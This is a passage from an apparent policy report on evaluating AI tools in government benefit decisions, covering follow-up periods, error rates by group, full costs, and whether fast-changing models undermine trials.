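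**Evaluations need long follow-up to count the delays caused by wrong decisions.** Suppose a tool shortens 1,000 decisions by ten days each, saving applicants 10,000 days of waiting. If 40 more people than before are wrongly refused, and each waits 200 days for an appeal to correct it, that adds 8,000 days and leaves a net saving of 2,000. An evaluation that stopped after three months would record almost all of the saving and none of the appeals.

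A staggered rollout alone won't solve this, because the comparison ends when the last office gets the tool. The agency would have to withhold it from a few offices for a couple of years. Managers may object to withholding a useful tool, but nobody will know whether it is useful until the results are in. The agency could agree in advance to end the comparison early if the benefit or harm proved large.

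**Error rates by group.** Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of correct claims from one group and 7% from another. An evaluator needs about 2,200 correct claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and would usually miss it with only 200 from each. For small minorities, an agency may have to combine several years of data. It also has to check a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate how many errors the model missed.

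An agency can't measure bias against disabled people if it doesn't know who is disabled, and privacy concerns or laws may keep it from asking. A national statistics office could match the agency's scores to the records it holds and return only totals for each group. The agency would learn its error rates without holding sensitive details that it could feed into the model.

**Full costs.** Suppose a tool saves ten minutes on each of 100,000 decisions a year in an office where staff time costs £24 an hour.

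| Item | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Staff time saved | £400,000 |
| Licences and computing | −£120,000 |
| Training | −£40,000 |
| Four minutes to check each result | −£160,000 |
| 200 extra appeals at £500 each | −£100,000 |
| **Net result** | **−£20,000** |

If the agency counted only the first two lines of the table, it would report a gain of £280,000. Even the full table leaves out the time applicants spend correcting mistakes. The comparison with an ordinary upgrade also matters, because linking two old systems might save more than AI and cost less to run.

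The study of openness is the hardest of the five, because news of an agency's criteria would soon spread from one region to the next. The difference between regions would then understate how much cheating results from publishing the criteria.

### Do models change too fast for trials?

A manager could reasonably doubt that this research is worth doing, because its findings may be out of date by the time they are published. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions published its Copilot evaluation in 2026, using data from a trial that began in October 2024. Zuiderwijk and colleagues finished their search in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. An old result, such as the Irish central bank's loss on its data task, can also do harm if it discourages an agency from using a tool that has since improved. Dwivedi and colleagues, whose work Zuiderwijk's team discuss, argue that AI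 develops so quickly that officials rarely have time to respond, and that governments should plan for the short to medium term.

Researchers can test something that will still matter after the model is replaced, as the Los Angeles experiment did with levels of accuracy. An agency can also test access to an up-to-date tool rather than one version, by letting the supplier upgrade the software during the trial and recording the dates. The agency would learn whether having the tool helps, but not how much each version contributed.

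Agencies can also keep a set of several hundred closed cases with verified answers and test every new model on it. The test might take a day, and would show whether the new model makes more mistakes than the previous one, or different mistakes. Agencies would then need a full trial only when the tool changes how staff or claimants behave.

These replies are weaker when AI takes on a different role. Experiments in which a caseworker reads each suggestion provide little evidence about an agent that requests documents, assesses what claimants send and drafts the decision for thousands of claims. Researchers will have to study such agents afresh, and some of their results will be late.

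Not every tool needs a trial. Usage records and a short staff survey are probably enough for a low-risk writing aid. A trial is worth a year's delay for a model that helps decide who gets money, since the Dutch government has spent much longer than that compensating parents.
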